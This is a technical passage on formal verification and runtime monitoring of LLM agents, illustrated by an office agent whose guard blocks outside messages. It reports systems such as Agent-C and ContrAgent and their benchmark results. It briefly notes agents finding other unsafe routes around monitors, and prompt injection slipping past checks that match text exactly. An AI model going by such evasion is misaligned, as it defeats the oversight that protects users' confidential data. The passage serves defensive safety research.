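Fairness in the agent's choices is not enough if answering depends on the owner, because the answer may never be available. Suppose the request is for a report to an outside auditor, so answering it means sending a message outside. The agent reads the salary file to write the report, and the owner never approves anything again. The guard keeps the report from leaving, so the request stays open forever.

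We therefore need an assumption about the owner, such as GF approve, where approve now stands for approving the auditor. This means that the owner approves the auditor infinitely often. The response property still fails, because the agent could read another confidential file after every approval. Answering is then available infinitely often but never stays available, so this run satisfies weak fairness. *Strong fairness* excludes the run by requiring the agent to take infinitely often any action that is available infinitely often. In LTL this is GF available → GF taken. With GF approve and strong fairness, the auditor gets the report.

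The model checker does not test whether such assumptions are true, and nothing about an LLM guarantees fair choices. A program can supply some of the fairness itself. Fisher's *Agent Deliberation in an Executable Temporal Framework* runs temporal formulas directly as agent programs. The interpreter keeps a list of everything that must eventually happen and, at each step, tries to make as much of it true as it can, starting with the oldest item. For an LLM agent, a scheduler could regularly forbid everything except answering the oldest request that can be answered. We would then only need to assume that the LLM produces an answer when that is its only option.

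### The cost of checking, and programs with beliefs

The time to check an LTL formula grows linearly with the size of the model but, in the worst case, exponentially with the length of the formula. For CTL, it grows only in proportion to the product of the two. Most formulas are short, so the size of the model is usually the main limit. With twenty recipients and twenty requests, the office agent's model would already have about two trillion states.

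Long formulas can also be a problem, particularly when they contain many assumptions. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, had this problem when checking the code of a satellite controller. The controller is a *BDI agent*, a program that stores its beliefs, desires and intentions as explicit data and uses them to choose a plan. They write the properties to be checked in propositional LTL with extra operators, including B for what the agent believes, I for what it intends and A for the action it has just performed.

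One way to verify an agent is to prove that it never believes something bad is happening, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. This involves listing the inputs the agent could receive and replacing the outside world with a random source of those inputs. A modified Java virtual machine then runs the actual program, returning to every random choice to try the alternatives. For a rescue robot, this method verified G(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty)), which means that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the missing person or that the area is empty. Proving that the robot really finds the person required assuming working sensors, working motors and a person who stays still.

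The same division applies to the office agent. Its flag is in effect a belief that it is blocked, and a check of its choices would establish that it never sends anything outside while it believes this. The check would not establish that the flag is correct, and the flag would be wrong if someone forgot to mark the salary file as confidential.

For the satellites, Dennis and colleagues report these sizes and times on a dual-core laptop:

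| Property | Combined states | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite takes its position; thrusters cannot fail | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, but one thruster can fail and repairs succeed | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| It takes its position or believes a thruster is broken; three can fail | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| The leader gets four satellites into a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| The leader moves four satellites from a square to a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

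All five properties are liveness properties, and most hold only under assumptions such as "planning succeeds" or "every satellite responds". Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove the second result for all three thrusters, but the extra assumptions made the automaton too large to build in reasonable time. The times do not closely follow the number of states, because each new state requires running real code, some of which is slow.

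The effort did uncover bugs that simulation and testing had missed. For example, the program had no suitable plan if a report of a broken thruster arrived after it had aborted its manoeuvre. Fisher and colleagues describe another, in which a satellite that received new orders while recovering from a fuel leak could try to move to two places at once.

An LLM has no list of beliefs that a checker could read in this way, so in an LLM agent the method applies to the surrounding code, such as the guard and its flag.

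### Monitors, safety and liveness

Unlike a model checker, a *monitor* needs no model of the agent, only the run so far. The three-state automaton above works as a monitor for the ordering property. It starts in "clear", follows each action as it happens and raises an alarm if it reaches "violated". If it receives each tool call before execution, it can also enforce the property by blocking any call that would lead to "violated". The office agent's flag stores the state of such a monitor.

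This works because the ordering property is a *safety property*, meaning that every run that violates it has a finite beginning whose every continuation also violates it. The monitor can refuse the action that would complete such a beginning. The response property is a *liveness property*, meaning that every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. A monitor therefore never detects a violation to prevent, and refusing actions would not produce an answer anyway. Many requirements combine the two kinds. For example, ¬sendout U approve consists of the safety property ¬sendout W approve and the liveness property F approve.

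*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses monitors with three verdicts: satisfied, violated, and neither yet. Its method, *progression*, rewrites the formula after each step into what the rest of the run must satisfy. Let φ be the ordering property, which corresponds to the state clear. After the agent reads a confidential file, the formula becomes (¬sendout W approve) ∧ φ, which corresponds to blocked. An approval turns this back into φ, and a message outside turns it into "false", which corresponds to violated. The monitor never reports "satisfied" for the ordering property, since a breach could always come later. For the response property, it always reports "neither yet".

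In their system, an LLM labels each step with the propositions that hold, and progression tracks their order. They proved that the "satisfied" and "violated" verdicts are correct if the labels are. They tested the system on logs of LLM agents delivering packages, cooking and doing science experiments in simulated environments. Small labelling models combined with progression detected violations better than the largest LLMs judging the logs directly. Giving these LLMs the correct labels did not reliably help, which suggests that much of their difficulty was in tracking the order.

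In artificial logs, smaller models began to fail when two related events were about ten steps apart. The strongest models handled this simple pattern but did worse on a more complex one. Current judges may do better, because these models had no tools and included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have overtaken. Progression makes no such mistakes, however far apart the events are, and most of the labels come from the office agent's tool calls without an LLM.

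Other projects use propositional formulas in similar ways. *LogicGuard* (2025) converts LTL constraints into Büchi automata and checks each step an LLM agent proposes in household tasks and in Minecraft. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) checks records of tool calls against LTL formulas, using hooks in the agent's software.

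Most LLM agents work on tasks that end, and on finite runs "eventually" means "before the end". The response property therefore fails if a run ends with an open request. *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (2025) relies on the fact that every LTL formula over finite runs has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, which accepts or rejects when the run stops. However, some formulas, such as GF approve, change meaning on finite runs. GF approve then means only that the last action is an approval, so it no longer works as a fairness assumption.

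A monitor can now stop the agent from finishing while a request is open. *MENTOR* (2026), which checks an agent's tool calls before they run, includes obligations that the agent must meet before declaring itself done. But "never finish with an open request" is a safety property, and an agent can satisfy it by reading files forever. *MENTOR* therefore also identifies calls that would make progress and either suggests them to the agent or makes the LLM more likely to generate them.

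Blocking unsafe actions may do little to help an agent complete its task. Dantas and colleagues found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way of enforcing rules on LLM agents, but that its guarantees covered only single steps or short stretches. In one study they cite, monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because the agents found other unsafe routes. Although this is only one study, it is a reason to measure completed tasks as well as blocked actions.

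### What LTL cannot state

A theorem that goes back to Kamp (1968) determines the expressiveness of LTL exactly. LTL can state the same properties of runs as first-order logic whose variables range over positions, with "earlier than" as the only relation between them. In that notation the ordering property is:

```
∀i (readconf(i) → ¬∃j (i < j ∧ sendout(j) ∧ ¬∃k (i < k ∧ k < j ∧ approve(k))))
```

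Some simple properties fall outside this class. Wolper showed in 1983 that no LTL formula expresses "p holds at every even step" while leaving the odd steps free. The formula p ∧ G(p → XX p) is too strong because if p holds at one odd step, it must also hold at every later odd step. A two-state automaton can check the property, and second-order logic can express it by referring to the set of even positions. In practice, one can add a bit called "even" to the model that flips at every step and write G(even → p).

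LTL also cannot state the secrecy property, because an LTL formula is true or false of a single run, and secrecy depends on how several runs compare. CTL does not capture the veto property either. Its E quantifier can express that a run with no outside messages exists, but that run might depend on the agent's cooperation.

The recipient property runs into the lack of variables. The single proposition approve does not record whom the owner approved, so a formula that uses it cannot tell whether approval of the auditor came before a message to the auditor or to a rival. If the recipients are known in advance, we can write one formula for each recipient r:

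```
¬send_r W approve_r
```

Dennis and colleagues did much the same for their rescue robot, writing "every square" on a three-by-three grid as nine separate conditions. If new recipients can appear at any time, no finite list of formulas is enough. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a first-order temporal logic, which has variables for such data.

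## Proving temporal properties when the data are unbounded

The recipient property requires each outside message to follow an approval of the same recipient. With unlimited recipients, no finite set of propositions about single actions can express this. With n propositions, each action has one of at most 2ⁿ combinations of truth values, so among more than 2ⁿ recipients, at least two have approvals with the same combination. If these are the auditor and a rival, no formula built from these propositions distinguishes the run approve(auditor), send(m, auditor) from the run approve(rival), send(m, auditor), although only the first satisfies the property.

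*First-order temporal logic* adds variables and quantifiers:

```
∀r ( Outside(r) → ( ¬∃m send(m, r)  W  approve(r) ) )
```

The quantifier over r stands outside the W, so r keeps the same value along the whole run. If each side of the W had its own quantifier, approval of any one recipient would permit messages to everyone.

Alternatively, the model can do the remembering. The fluent Approved already records past approvals, so it is enough to compare each message with the list at that moment:

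```
G ∀m ∀r ( (send(m, r) ∧ Outside(r)) → Approved(r) )
```

The condition now concerns one moment at a time, but the state contains a list that can grow for ever.

### Why no algorithm can check every action theory

Action theories with growing lists can simulate any computer program. The easiest way to show this is to simulate a *counter machine*, which has two natural-number counters and a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction either adds one to a counter, or tests whether a counter is zero and subtracts one if it is not. Minsky showed in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that these machines can compute whatever a Turing machine can, so no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it halts.

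To encode the machine, let the value of counter 1 be the number of objects for which a fluent C1 holds:

```
C1(x, do(a, s))   ↔  a = inc1(x) ∨ (C1(x, s) ∧ a ≠ dec1(x))

Poss(inc1(x), s)  ↔  Adds1(s)  ∧ ¬C1(x, s)
Poss(dec1(x), s)  ↔  Tests1(s) ∧ C1(x, s)
Poss(zero1, s)    ↔  Tests1(s) ∧ ¬∃x C1(x, s)
```

Adds1 means that the current instruction adds to counter 1, and Tests1 means that it tests counter 1. The second counter works the same way, and one more fluent records the current instruction. There are infinitely many objects, so an action can always add another one, and it doesn't matter which. The machine halts exactly when the theory satisfies EF halted, so an algorithm that checked such formulas over every action theory would solve the halting problem.

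The office agent already has something close to a counter, because its list of open requests grows with each new request and shrinks with each answer.

*Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) lists several restrictions on Golog programs that make checking decidable. One limits formulas to two variables, allows only simple kinds of effect, and lets programs pick arguments only from finite sets. The office agent picks recipients from an infinite set, so it does not meet this restriction.

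### Bounded action theories

De Giacomo and colleagues (2015) restrict how much can be true at once, but not how many objects exist. An action theory is *bounded* by b if, in every situation that possible actions can produce, each fluent holds of fewer than b tuples of objects. An infinite run may still involve infinitely many objects, as long as fluents stop holding of earlier ones.

De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a warehouse with k storage locations and a shipping dock. An item can arrive if the dock is empty, a robot can move an item to any free location, and an item at the dock can be shipped. Each of the k+1 places holds at most one item, so the fluent At(x, l, s), "item x is at location l", holds of at most k+1 pairs at a time. The list of locations also has k+1 entries and never changes. They therefore give the bound as k+1, although "fewer than b" strictly requires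 b = k+2. Any number of items can pass through the warehouse over time.

The warehouse has infinitely many situations, but many differ only in which items are involved. Call an object *active* if it occurs in some fluent or if the axioms name it. De Giacomo and colleagues treat two situations as one state if renaming the active objects turns one into the other. With a single shelf (k = 1), four states remain:

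| State | arrive | move | ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | item at dock | – | – |
| Item at dock | – | item on shelf | empty |
| Item on shelf | both occupied | item at dock | – |
| Both occupied | – | – | item on shelf |

This merging is safe because the axioms treat all unnamed items alike. If an action is possible in one situation, the renamed action is possible in the renamed situation, and the results again match. The renaming must also leave every object that was active just before the action unchanged, so that the finite system can track a particular item for as long as it stays in the warehouse.

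An algorithm builds the system state by state. In each state it tries every action, with arguments drawn from the active objects and a few spare ones. If the result matches an existing state, the algorithm adds an arrow to that state. Otherwise it creates a new state. It reuses old names wherever it can, so it uses at most 2b′ + N objects, where b′ is the largest possible number of active objects and N is the largest number of arguments an action takes. Finitely many objects can form only finitely many states, so the construction ends.

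De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the finite system satisfies the same formulas as the infinite one, for a first-order version of the μ-calculus, a temporal logic that covers both LTL and CTL. The one restriction on the formulas is that a variable can keep its value from one situation to the next only while its object stays active. The logic can therefore express "every item in the warehouse can eventually be shipped", but not "an item that has left can come back".

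Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. Without it, one could write a formula requiring n+1 different items to appear one after another. The formula would be true of the real warehouse but false in any finite system that uses only n names.

Checking these formulas is EXPTIME-complete when b dominates the size of the theory and fluents have a limited number of arguments. An algorithm can check them in time exponential in b, but no algorithm can do so in polynomial time. The result also holds when the initial description is incomplete, for example when it leaves open whether file f2 is confidential. The description can be completed in only finitely many ways, up to renaming, and the algorithm checks each one.

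### Bounding the office agent

The office agent's theory is not bounded, because the owner can always approve another recipient or make another request. The predicate Outside also holds of infinitely many recipients, but we can easily fix this by listing the insiders and defining everyone else as an outsider. We also have to move the guard into the precondition of send, because the theorem covers action theories and not programs. This doesn't change the possible runs, because the office program only repeats the same choices.

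Only the second of the two formulas for the recipient property satisfies the restriction on variables. The first violates it because it follows a recipient from before the approval, when that recipient may not be active. To express the second, we add a fluent that records the latest message and its recipient, because the logic describes situations and not actions.

The growing lists still have to be bounded, and De Giacomo and colleagues offer two general ways to bound a theory. The first is to block any action that would exceed the limit. If the limit is 100 approved recipients, the owner cannot approve a 101st. A request that requires sending a report to a new auditor may then stay open for ever, because the fairness assumption that the owner keeps approving the auditor can no longer be true. De Giacomo and colleagues advise including actions that remove entries, but the office agent has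 no action for withdrawing an approval.

The second way is to let facts expire unless something renews them. If an approval lasts for 100 further actions, at most 101 recipients can be approved at once. The agent will refuse to write to an auditor whose approval has lapsed, even though the recipient property would allow the message. Expiry would be a poor choice for the open requests, because every request would soon disappear from the list, and "every open request eventually stops being open" would be true even if the agent never answered anything.

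Both changes remove runs from the model, whereas discarding the approved list for model checking added some. A violation in the bounded model is therefore also a violation by the original agent, but a proof about the bounded model does not cover the original agent's longer lists. The proof fully applies to the real software only if that software enforces the same limit or expiry. That may be a reasonable design, but it has to be implemented, and the theorem does not establish that it was.

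De Giacomo and colleagues also show that an algorithm can check whether a theory stays within a proposed bound b, provided the initial situation is within that bound. The theory of the original office agent fails this check for every b.

The recipient property can be proven without bounding the number of recipients. The induction given earlier does this, and a model checker can too if the model tracks only one arbitrary outsider, r0. The model keeps only the flag and one bit for whether r0 is approved, and it lets the agent write to everyone else freely. It has four states and includes every run of the original. It satisfies ¬send_r0 W approve_r0, and since r0 was arbitrary, the same holds for every outsider. This method works because the guard looks up one recipient at a time. It would not help with a rule that depends on how many recipients are approved, which is the kind of information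 the counter machine uses.

### Checking tool arguments at run time

An unlimited number of possible recipients is much less of a problem when monitoring a running agent, because the run so far is finite and a monitor for the recipient property only has to store the names approved so far. Propositional monitors cannot store these names by themselves, and two recent systems for LLM agents add this data in different ways.

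Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, put the comparison of arguments into the rule itself. In the language of their system, Agent-C, the recipient property would look like this:

```
Before( send(to = r1),      state(outside(r1)) == true,
        approve(who = r2),  r1 == r2 )
```

Under this rule, every call to send that meets the first line's condition requires an earlier call to approve that meets the second line's. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic. Before each tool call, it uses the solver Z3 to check whether the run, extended by that call, could still be completed in a way that satisfies the rule. Unless Z3 confirms that it could, Agent-C discards the call and has the LLM generate another. With open-weight models, Agent-C can return to an earlier point in the generated text, but with closed models it has to prompt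 again.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run has complied so far, any tool call Agent-C allows keeps it compliant. They assume that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime. Agent-C cannot force the LLM to make a call that a rule still requires, so if the LLM stops before making it, the run ends with an error. Approvals have to appear in the record of tool calls, so for their tests Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records the user's confirmation. If the LLM can call such a tool without the owner's consent, the theorem still holds, but the recorded approval is weak evidence that the owner approved.

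They tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which has 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks with an LLM playing the customer. The figures compare each model without and with Agent-C:

| Model and setting | Runs that followed the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
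| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

The theorem predicts the 100% figures when the test uses the same rules that Agent-C enforces. The second column is more informative because it shows that enforcing the rules did not reduce the number of tasks completed. In 17 further retail tasks where the customer asked for something forbidden, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of cases without Agent-C and in none with it. Newer models may break fewer rules unaided. Agent-C added moderate overhead. With the open model Qwen3-32B, the average ordinary task took 480 seconds instead of 333, and peak memory use rose by about 3%.

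*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which keeps the temporal logic propositional. Ordinary code examines each call and its arguments and computes a fixed set of true-or-false values. For example, the predicate Match(f, k) is true if field f of the call equals a value stored earlier under the key k. For the recipient property, the code would have to maintain the approved list and report whether each recipient is on it. The temporal formula would then be just G(sendout → listed). The 2ⁿ argument above doesn't apply here because "listed" depends on the history, not only the current action, but the correctness of the check now also depends on the code that keeps the list.

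Each ContrAgent rule is a contract with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent, so a report can show which of the two failed. ContrAgent blocks a call if it detects that the call would make a violation permanent. The detection method raises no false alarms about the formula, but for some formulas it detects a violation later than it could. If a response is still due when the agent tries to finish, ContrAgent reminds the agent, then records a failure if the response never comes.

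The only live test used SOPBench, with 40 tasks in each of seven customer-service domains and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second LLM checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

ContrAgent added a median of 0.135 seconds per task, compared with 1.34 seconds for the second LLM. ContrAgent's work per call does not grow with the length of the run, whereas Agent-C gives Z3 the whole run each time. No test compares the two systems directly.

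The evidence is weaker for prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in the text that tools return. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs of 22 models from the AgentDojo benchmark, and ContrAgent's checks would have cut the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. A replay cannot show what an agent would have tried after a block. The legitimate recipients listed in the rules also came from each task's reference solution, which a real deployment would not have. A variant with rules learned from the attacks reached 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues tested it on those same attacks.

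These checks compare values as text, so if the LLM rewrites an attacker's address enough that it no longer matches the original, ContrAgent does not treat it as untrusted. The recipient property is less exposed to this problem because its guard accepts only names on a list.

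## Logics for what agents can bring about and what they know

The veto property is that the owner of a blocked agent can prevent a message from going outside, whatever the agent does. It is not a claim about every run, because the owner may approve the auditor, and a message may then go outside. CTL cannot express what an owner is able to prevent.

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, defined a logic (ATL) for claims about what agents can bring about. ATL treats the system as a game in which every player has one or more moves in each state, and the players' moves together determine the next state. A *strategy* gives a player's move for every finite history of the game. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G p is true in a state if the players in the group A have strategies that keep p true from then on, however the others play. ATL also has ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X p, for making p true in the next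 state, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(p U q), for making q true eventually and keeping p true until then. The two quantifiers of CTL are special cases of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, which means "on every run" when A is empty and "on some run" when A contains every player.

The veto property becomes

```
⟨⟨⟩⟩G ( blocked → ⟨⟨owner⟩⟩G ¬sendout )
```

The outer part of the formula applies to every reachable state. Alur and colleagues use a formula with the same structure to require that the controller at a railway crossing can keep out any train without permission to enter.

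The LLM's choices count as the opponent's moves, so the formula covers all of them without a model of how the LLM chooses. But the formula only describes what the owner can do, so an agent that talks the owner into an approval does not violate it.

### Computing the veto on a small game

Let the owner and the agent take turns, and ignore the approved list, so that the agent may write outside whenever the flag is down. Five states remain, and sendout is true only in the last:

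| State | Whose turn | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked-O | owner | approve → Free-A; wait → Blocked-A |
| Blocked-A | agent | anything the guard permits → Blocked-O |
| Free-O | owner | approve or wait → Free-A |
| Free-A | agent | read a confidential file → Blocked-O; send outside → Sent; anything else → Free-O |
| Sent | owner | approve or wait → Free-A |

To find where ⟨⟨owner⟩⟩G ¬sendout is true, the algorithm starts with all states in which sendout is false. It then repeatedly removes any state from which the owner cannot keep the game inside the remaining set for one more step. The owner can do so if it is the owner's turn and at least one move leads into the set, or if it is the agent's turn and every move does.

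1. The starting set is Blocked-O, Blocked-A, Free-O and Free-A.
2. Free-A drops out, because the agent can send a message outside.
3. Free-O drops out, because both of the owner's moves lead to Free-A.
4. Nothing else drops out. Waiting in Blocked-O leads to Blocked-A, and every move there leads back.

The two remaining states are exactly the blocked ones, so the veto property holds. The calculation also gives the owner's strategy, which is to wait. If the guard did not test the flag, the agent could send from Blocked-A. That state would then be removed together with Free-A, and both of the owner's states would be removed next, leaving the set empty.

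Ignoring the approved list is safe here because it only gives the agent extra moves, and an owner who can win against an agent with extra moves can also win against the real one. A simplification that gave the owner extra moves could lead to a proof that the owner can win when they actually can't.

### An owner who cannot see the block

Suppose the owner sees approvals and outgoing messages but not which files the agent reads. Blocked-O and Free-O then look the same to the owner, even if the owner remembers the game so far. A strategy must therefore assign the same move to both.

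Waiting still works from Blocked-O, even if the owner cannot see the flag. If a strategy only has to succeed from the actual state, the veto property still holds. But the owner cannot know that waiting will succeed, because the state might be Free-O, where the agent could soon write to an approved outsider. Under a stricter definition of ability, one strategy must work from every state the owner considers possible. ⟨⟨owner⟩⟩G ¬sendout is then false in both blocked states, and the veto property fails.

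The missing information matters more if the owner also has work to get done. Suppose the owner should approve an auditor when the agent is free and wait when it is blocked. An owner who doesn't see the flag will sometimes lift a block by accident or withhold a harmless approval. Showing the owner the flag would solve this problem and is easy to do.

### What each addition costs

| Logic | Cost of checking a finite game | Assumptions |
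|---|---|---|
| ATL | proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula | everyone sees the whole state; no fairness assumptions |
| ATL with strong fairness | polynomial memory (PSPACE) | everyone sees the whole state |
| ATL\* | doubly exponential time (2EXPTIME-complete) | everyone sees the whole state |
| Strategy logic | decidable, but no fixed stack of exponentials bounds the time | everyone sees the whole state |
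| ATL with partial views and perfect recall, single players only | exponential time (EXPTIME-complete) | players take turns, and their own moves change only what they can see |
| ATL with partial views and perfect recall, teams | undecidable | at least two teammates, who see different things |

The case in the first row takes more computation than it appears to, because the number of states usually grows exponentially with the size of the system's description, as it did for CTL.

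ATL\* allows any LTL formula after the strategy quantifier, so it can express that the agent has a strategy for answering a request provided the owner keeps approving, written ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩(GF approve → F answer). For a fixed formula, model checking still takes time polynomial in the size of the game.

Strategy logic gives strategies names, so several claims can refer to the same strategy. It can express, for example, that no player would gain by being the only one to change strategy. ATL\* cannot even express that the owner has one strategy that allows both a run in which the agent never reads a confidential file and another in which it never writes outside.

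Partial views make the problem harder even for a single player. The office with a hidden flag does not quite satisfy the assumption in the table, since an approval lowers a flag that the owner cannot see. It is still decidable whether this one owner can keep messages in, because an algorithm can track which states the owner considers possible at each point. The algorithm can take exponential time, because the number of sets of states it may have to examine can grow exponentially with the number of states.

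Model checking ATL becomes undecidable for teams of agents with imperfect information and perfect recall. Alur and colleagues reported this, citing an unpublished result by Yannakakis, and Dima and Ţiplea (2011) supplied a full proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. For any Turing machine, they build a finite three-player game in which players 1 and 2 can keep a proposition "ok" true forever exactly when the machine never halts.

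Player 3's choices split the game into many possible histories. At every second step, the histories of that length together represent the machine's tape. Some stand for cells and others for the gaps between them. Player 1 cannot tell certain neighbouring histories apart, so must make the same move in both, and player 2 is constrained in the same way for other pairs. These constraints carry information along the tape, so the team can keep "ok" true only by simulating the machine correctly. The proof also covers the stricter definition of ability.

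For the office, this means that no algorithm can settle every case in which two owners who see different things must jointly prevent a message, though particular cases may still be easy. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that decidability returns when observations are hierarchical, for example when one owner sees everything the other sees. Limiting what the players remember also restores decidability.

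### Knowledge and common knowledge

*Epistemic logic* adds "the owner knows" to the language. The formula K_owner p is true in a state if p is true in every state the owner considers possible there. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies this definition at each moment in time. With the flag hidden, K_owner blocked is false in Blocked-O because the owner also considers Free-O possible. Epistemic logic can also express something close to the secrecy property, namely that outsiders cannot rule out any contents of the confidential files while the owner has approved nothing.

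A fact is *common knowledge* in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Equivalently, the fact holds in every situation that can be reached from the actual one in finitely many steps, where each step goes to a situation that some member considers possible in the one before.

Suppose it is common knowledge that the agent is blocked. The owner then ends the block by approving the auditor. A deputy sees this, but the owner isn't sure that the deputy was watching. Both know that the block is over, but this is not common knowledge, because the owner considers it possible that the deputy looked away and so doesn't know that the block is over.

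In the situation calculus, the fluent K(i, s′, s) holds when agent i considers situation s′ possible in situation s. Kelly and Pearce (2015) recount that Scherl and Levesque added knowledge-producing actions to the calculus. K has its own successor state axiom, so regression can turn a question about what the agent knows after an action into one about what the agent knew before it.

Common knowledge is harder because first-order logic cannot define "every finite chain". The usual remedy is a second-order axiom, but regression has no rule for it. Kelly (2008), in *Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reasoning in the Situation Calculus*, explains why one cannot simply add such a rule. In the example, the deputy's step is available only if the deputy looked away in the *middle* situation. The common knowledge operator describes only the ends of chains, so it cannot express this condition. Kelly cites a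 theorem of Baltag and colleagues from a related logic, which implies that common knowledge after an action is not, in general, equivalent to any formula about common knowledge before it.

Kelly's solution, which follows work by van Benthem and colleagues, is a richer language for chains. It borrows the notation of dynamic logic, a logic of programs, so that (owner ∪ deputy)\* means "any number of steps, each by the owner or the deputy". A chain may also contain tests and variables. PKnows(π, φ, s) means that φ holds wherever a chain of the form π can lead from s. If no action goes entirely unnoticed, the regression rule is

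```
PKnows(π, φ, do(a, s))  ↔  ∀b PKnows(T(π, a, b), φ_b, s)
```

Here b ranges over what might have happened instead of a, including nothing, and φ_b is φ regressed through b. The operator T rewrites the chain, adding a variable x for the latest action, which starts as a and must end as b. At each step, the new chain moves to a situation the person considers possible, picks a new x, and tests that they would have observed the same thing.

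In the example, a is approve(r1) and φ is ¬Blocked. The owner's step leaves x unchanged but can lead to a situation where the deputy looked away. The deputy's step can then change x to "nothing". Regressing ¬Blocked through "nothing" leaves ¬Blocked, which is false before the approval, so the end of the block is not common knowledge. If it had been common knowledge that the deputy was watching, x could not have changed, and the end of the block would have been common knowledge.

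Actions that nobody else sees, such as an agent silently reading files, add to the difficulty. Kelly handles them with a repeated calculation like the one that replaced the induction axiom for safety properties, and this calculation may not terminate. An owner who cannot see the agent reading files never knows that the agent is free, even just after an approval, because the agent may already have read another confidential file.

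Regression also leaves a question about chains at the initial situation S0, and that question is undecidable in general. It is decidable for finite domains, but the standard translation can make it exponentially longer. If the question is propositional and the modeller supplies a finite model of what everyone initially considers possible, checking takes polynomial time.

### Games in the situation calculus

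ATL model checking requires a finite game, but an action theory can describe infinitely many situations. In 2010, De Giacomo, Lespérance and Pearce combined the two in *situation calculus game structures*, in which an action theory describes the players' moves. Their method uses the same fixpoint algorithm as ATL model checking, but it represents states with a formula instead of a list and uses regression to compute each step backwards.

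For the office agent, let Sent be true just after a message has gone outside, and keep the approved list this time. The calculation starts from ¬Sent. The first round adds a condition for the agent's turns, namely that the flag is up or the list is empty, since otherwise the agent might be able to write to someone. The second round adds the same condition for the owner's turns. The third changes nothing, because the agent can neither lower the flag nor extend the list, and the owner can choose not to. The result is

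```
¬Sent ∧ ( Flag ∨ ¬∃r Approved(r) )
```

Every blocked situation satisfies this, so the veto property holds for any number of recipients. The formula also shows that an owner who has never approved anyone can keep everything in, even while the agent is free.

Such calculations do not always end. In *Infinite States Verification in Game-Theoretic Logics*, Kmiec (2013) tried the method on several small games with infinite domains, including a one-dimensional tic-tac-toe. The method settled many of the questions in a few rounds, but in some cases the formulas kept changing, and Kmiec had to add facts about the initial situation. He also wrote a verifier in Prolog that evaluates the properties from a given situation.

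### Tools, and uses with LLMs

MOCHA was the first ATL model checker. *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (2024) lists several successors, including MCMAS, EVE and STV, and builds on *VITAMIN* (2024), an extensible framework for both temporal and strategic logics. VITAMIN is still a prototype, though by late 2025 it supported 12 logics, according to *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (2025). *ATL\*AS* (2025) checks ATL\* and has a variant for finite runs, which suits agents whose tasks end.

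LLMs can help with the two hardest manual steps, writing the formula and finding the strategy. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,100 expert-written pairs of English sentences and formulas. A small fine-tuned model translated 84% of the test sentences correctly, about the same as the best proprietary model given a few examples (86%). The translations were graded by an LLM chosen because it agreed best with human experts. It is easy to make mistakes about groups when translating. For example, "The owners can stop the message" might mean that each owner can do so alone or only that they can do so together, and each meaning requires a different formula.

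In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) look for strategies in NatATL, a version of ATL that allows only strategies simple enough for people to follow. Each strategy is an ordered list of "if this, do that" rules, with a limit on the list's total size. The owner's veto needs one rule, "always wait". Searching all such lists takes time exponential in the size limit, so an LLM proposes a strategy and a model checker accepts or rejects it. With the open model Qwen3-32B, the system was right on 92% of outcomes. An accepted strategy comes with a proof that it works, but the LLM's failure to find a strategy doesn't prove that none exists.

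Applications to LLM agents are at an earlier stage. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports finding no earlier work that used strategic logic to check whether LLM agents follow negotiation protocols. It checks individual messages at run time because full model checking would be too slow for a live system. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) puts a symbolic guard and an explicit record of who knows what around LLM agents. Its theorems concern a restricted model of agents exchanging gossip, not the behaviour of the LLMs. In *Who Knows Who Knows?*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose an experiment to test whether LLM agents can reach approximate common knowledge by talking while they coordinate over keys and doors.

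Verifying the veto property does not require modelling the LLM's beliefs. A model checker such as MCMAS could already verify the property in the five-state game by treating the LLM as an unrestricted opponent, provided messages can leave only through the guard.

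## Higher-order logic: defining the agent and other logics in one system

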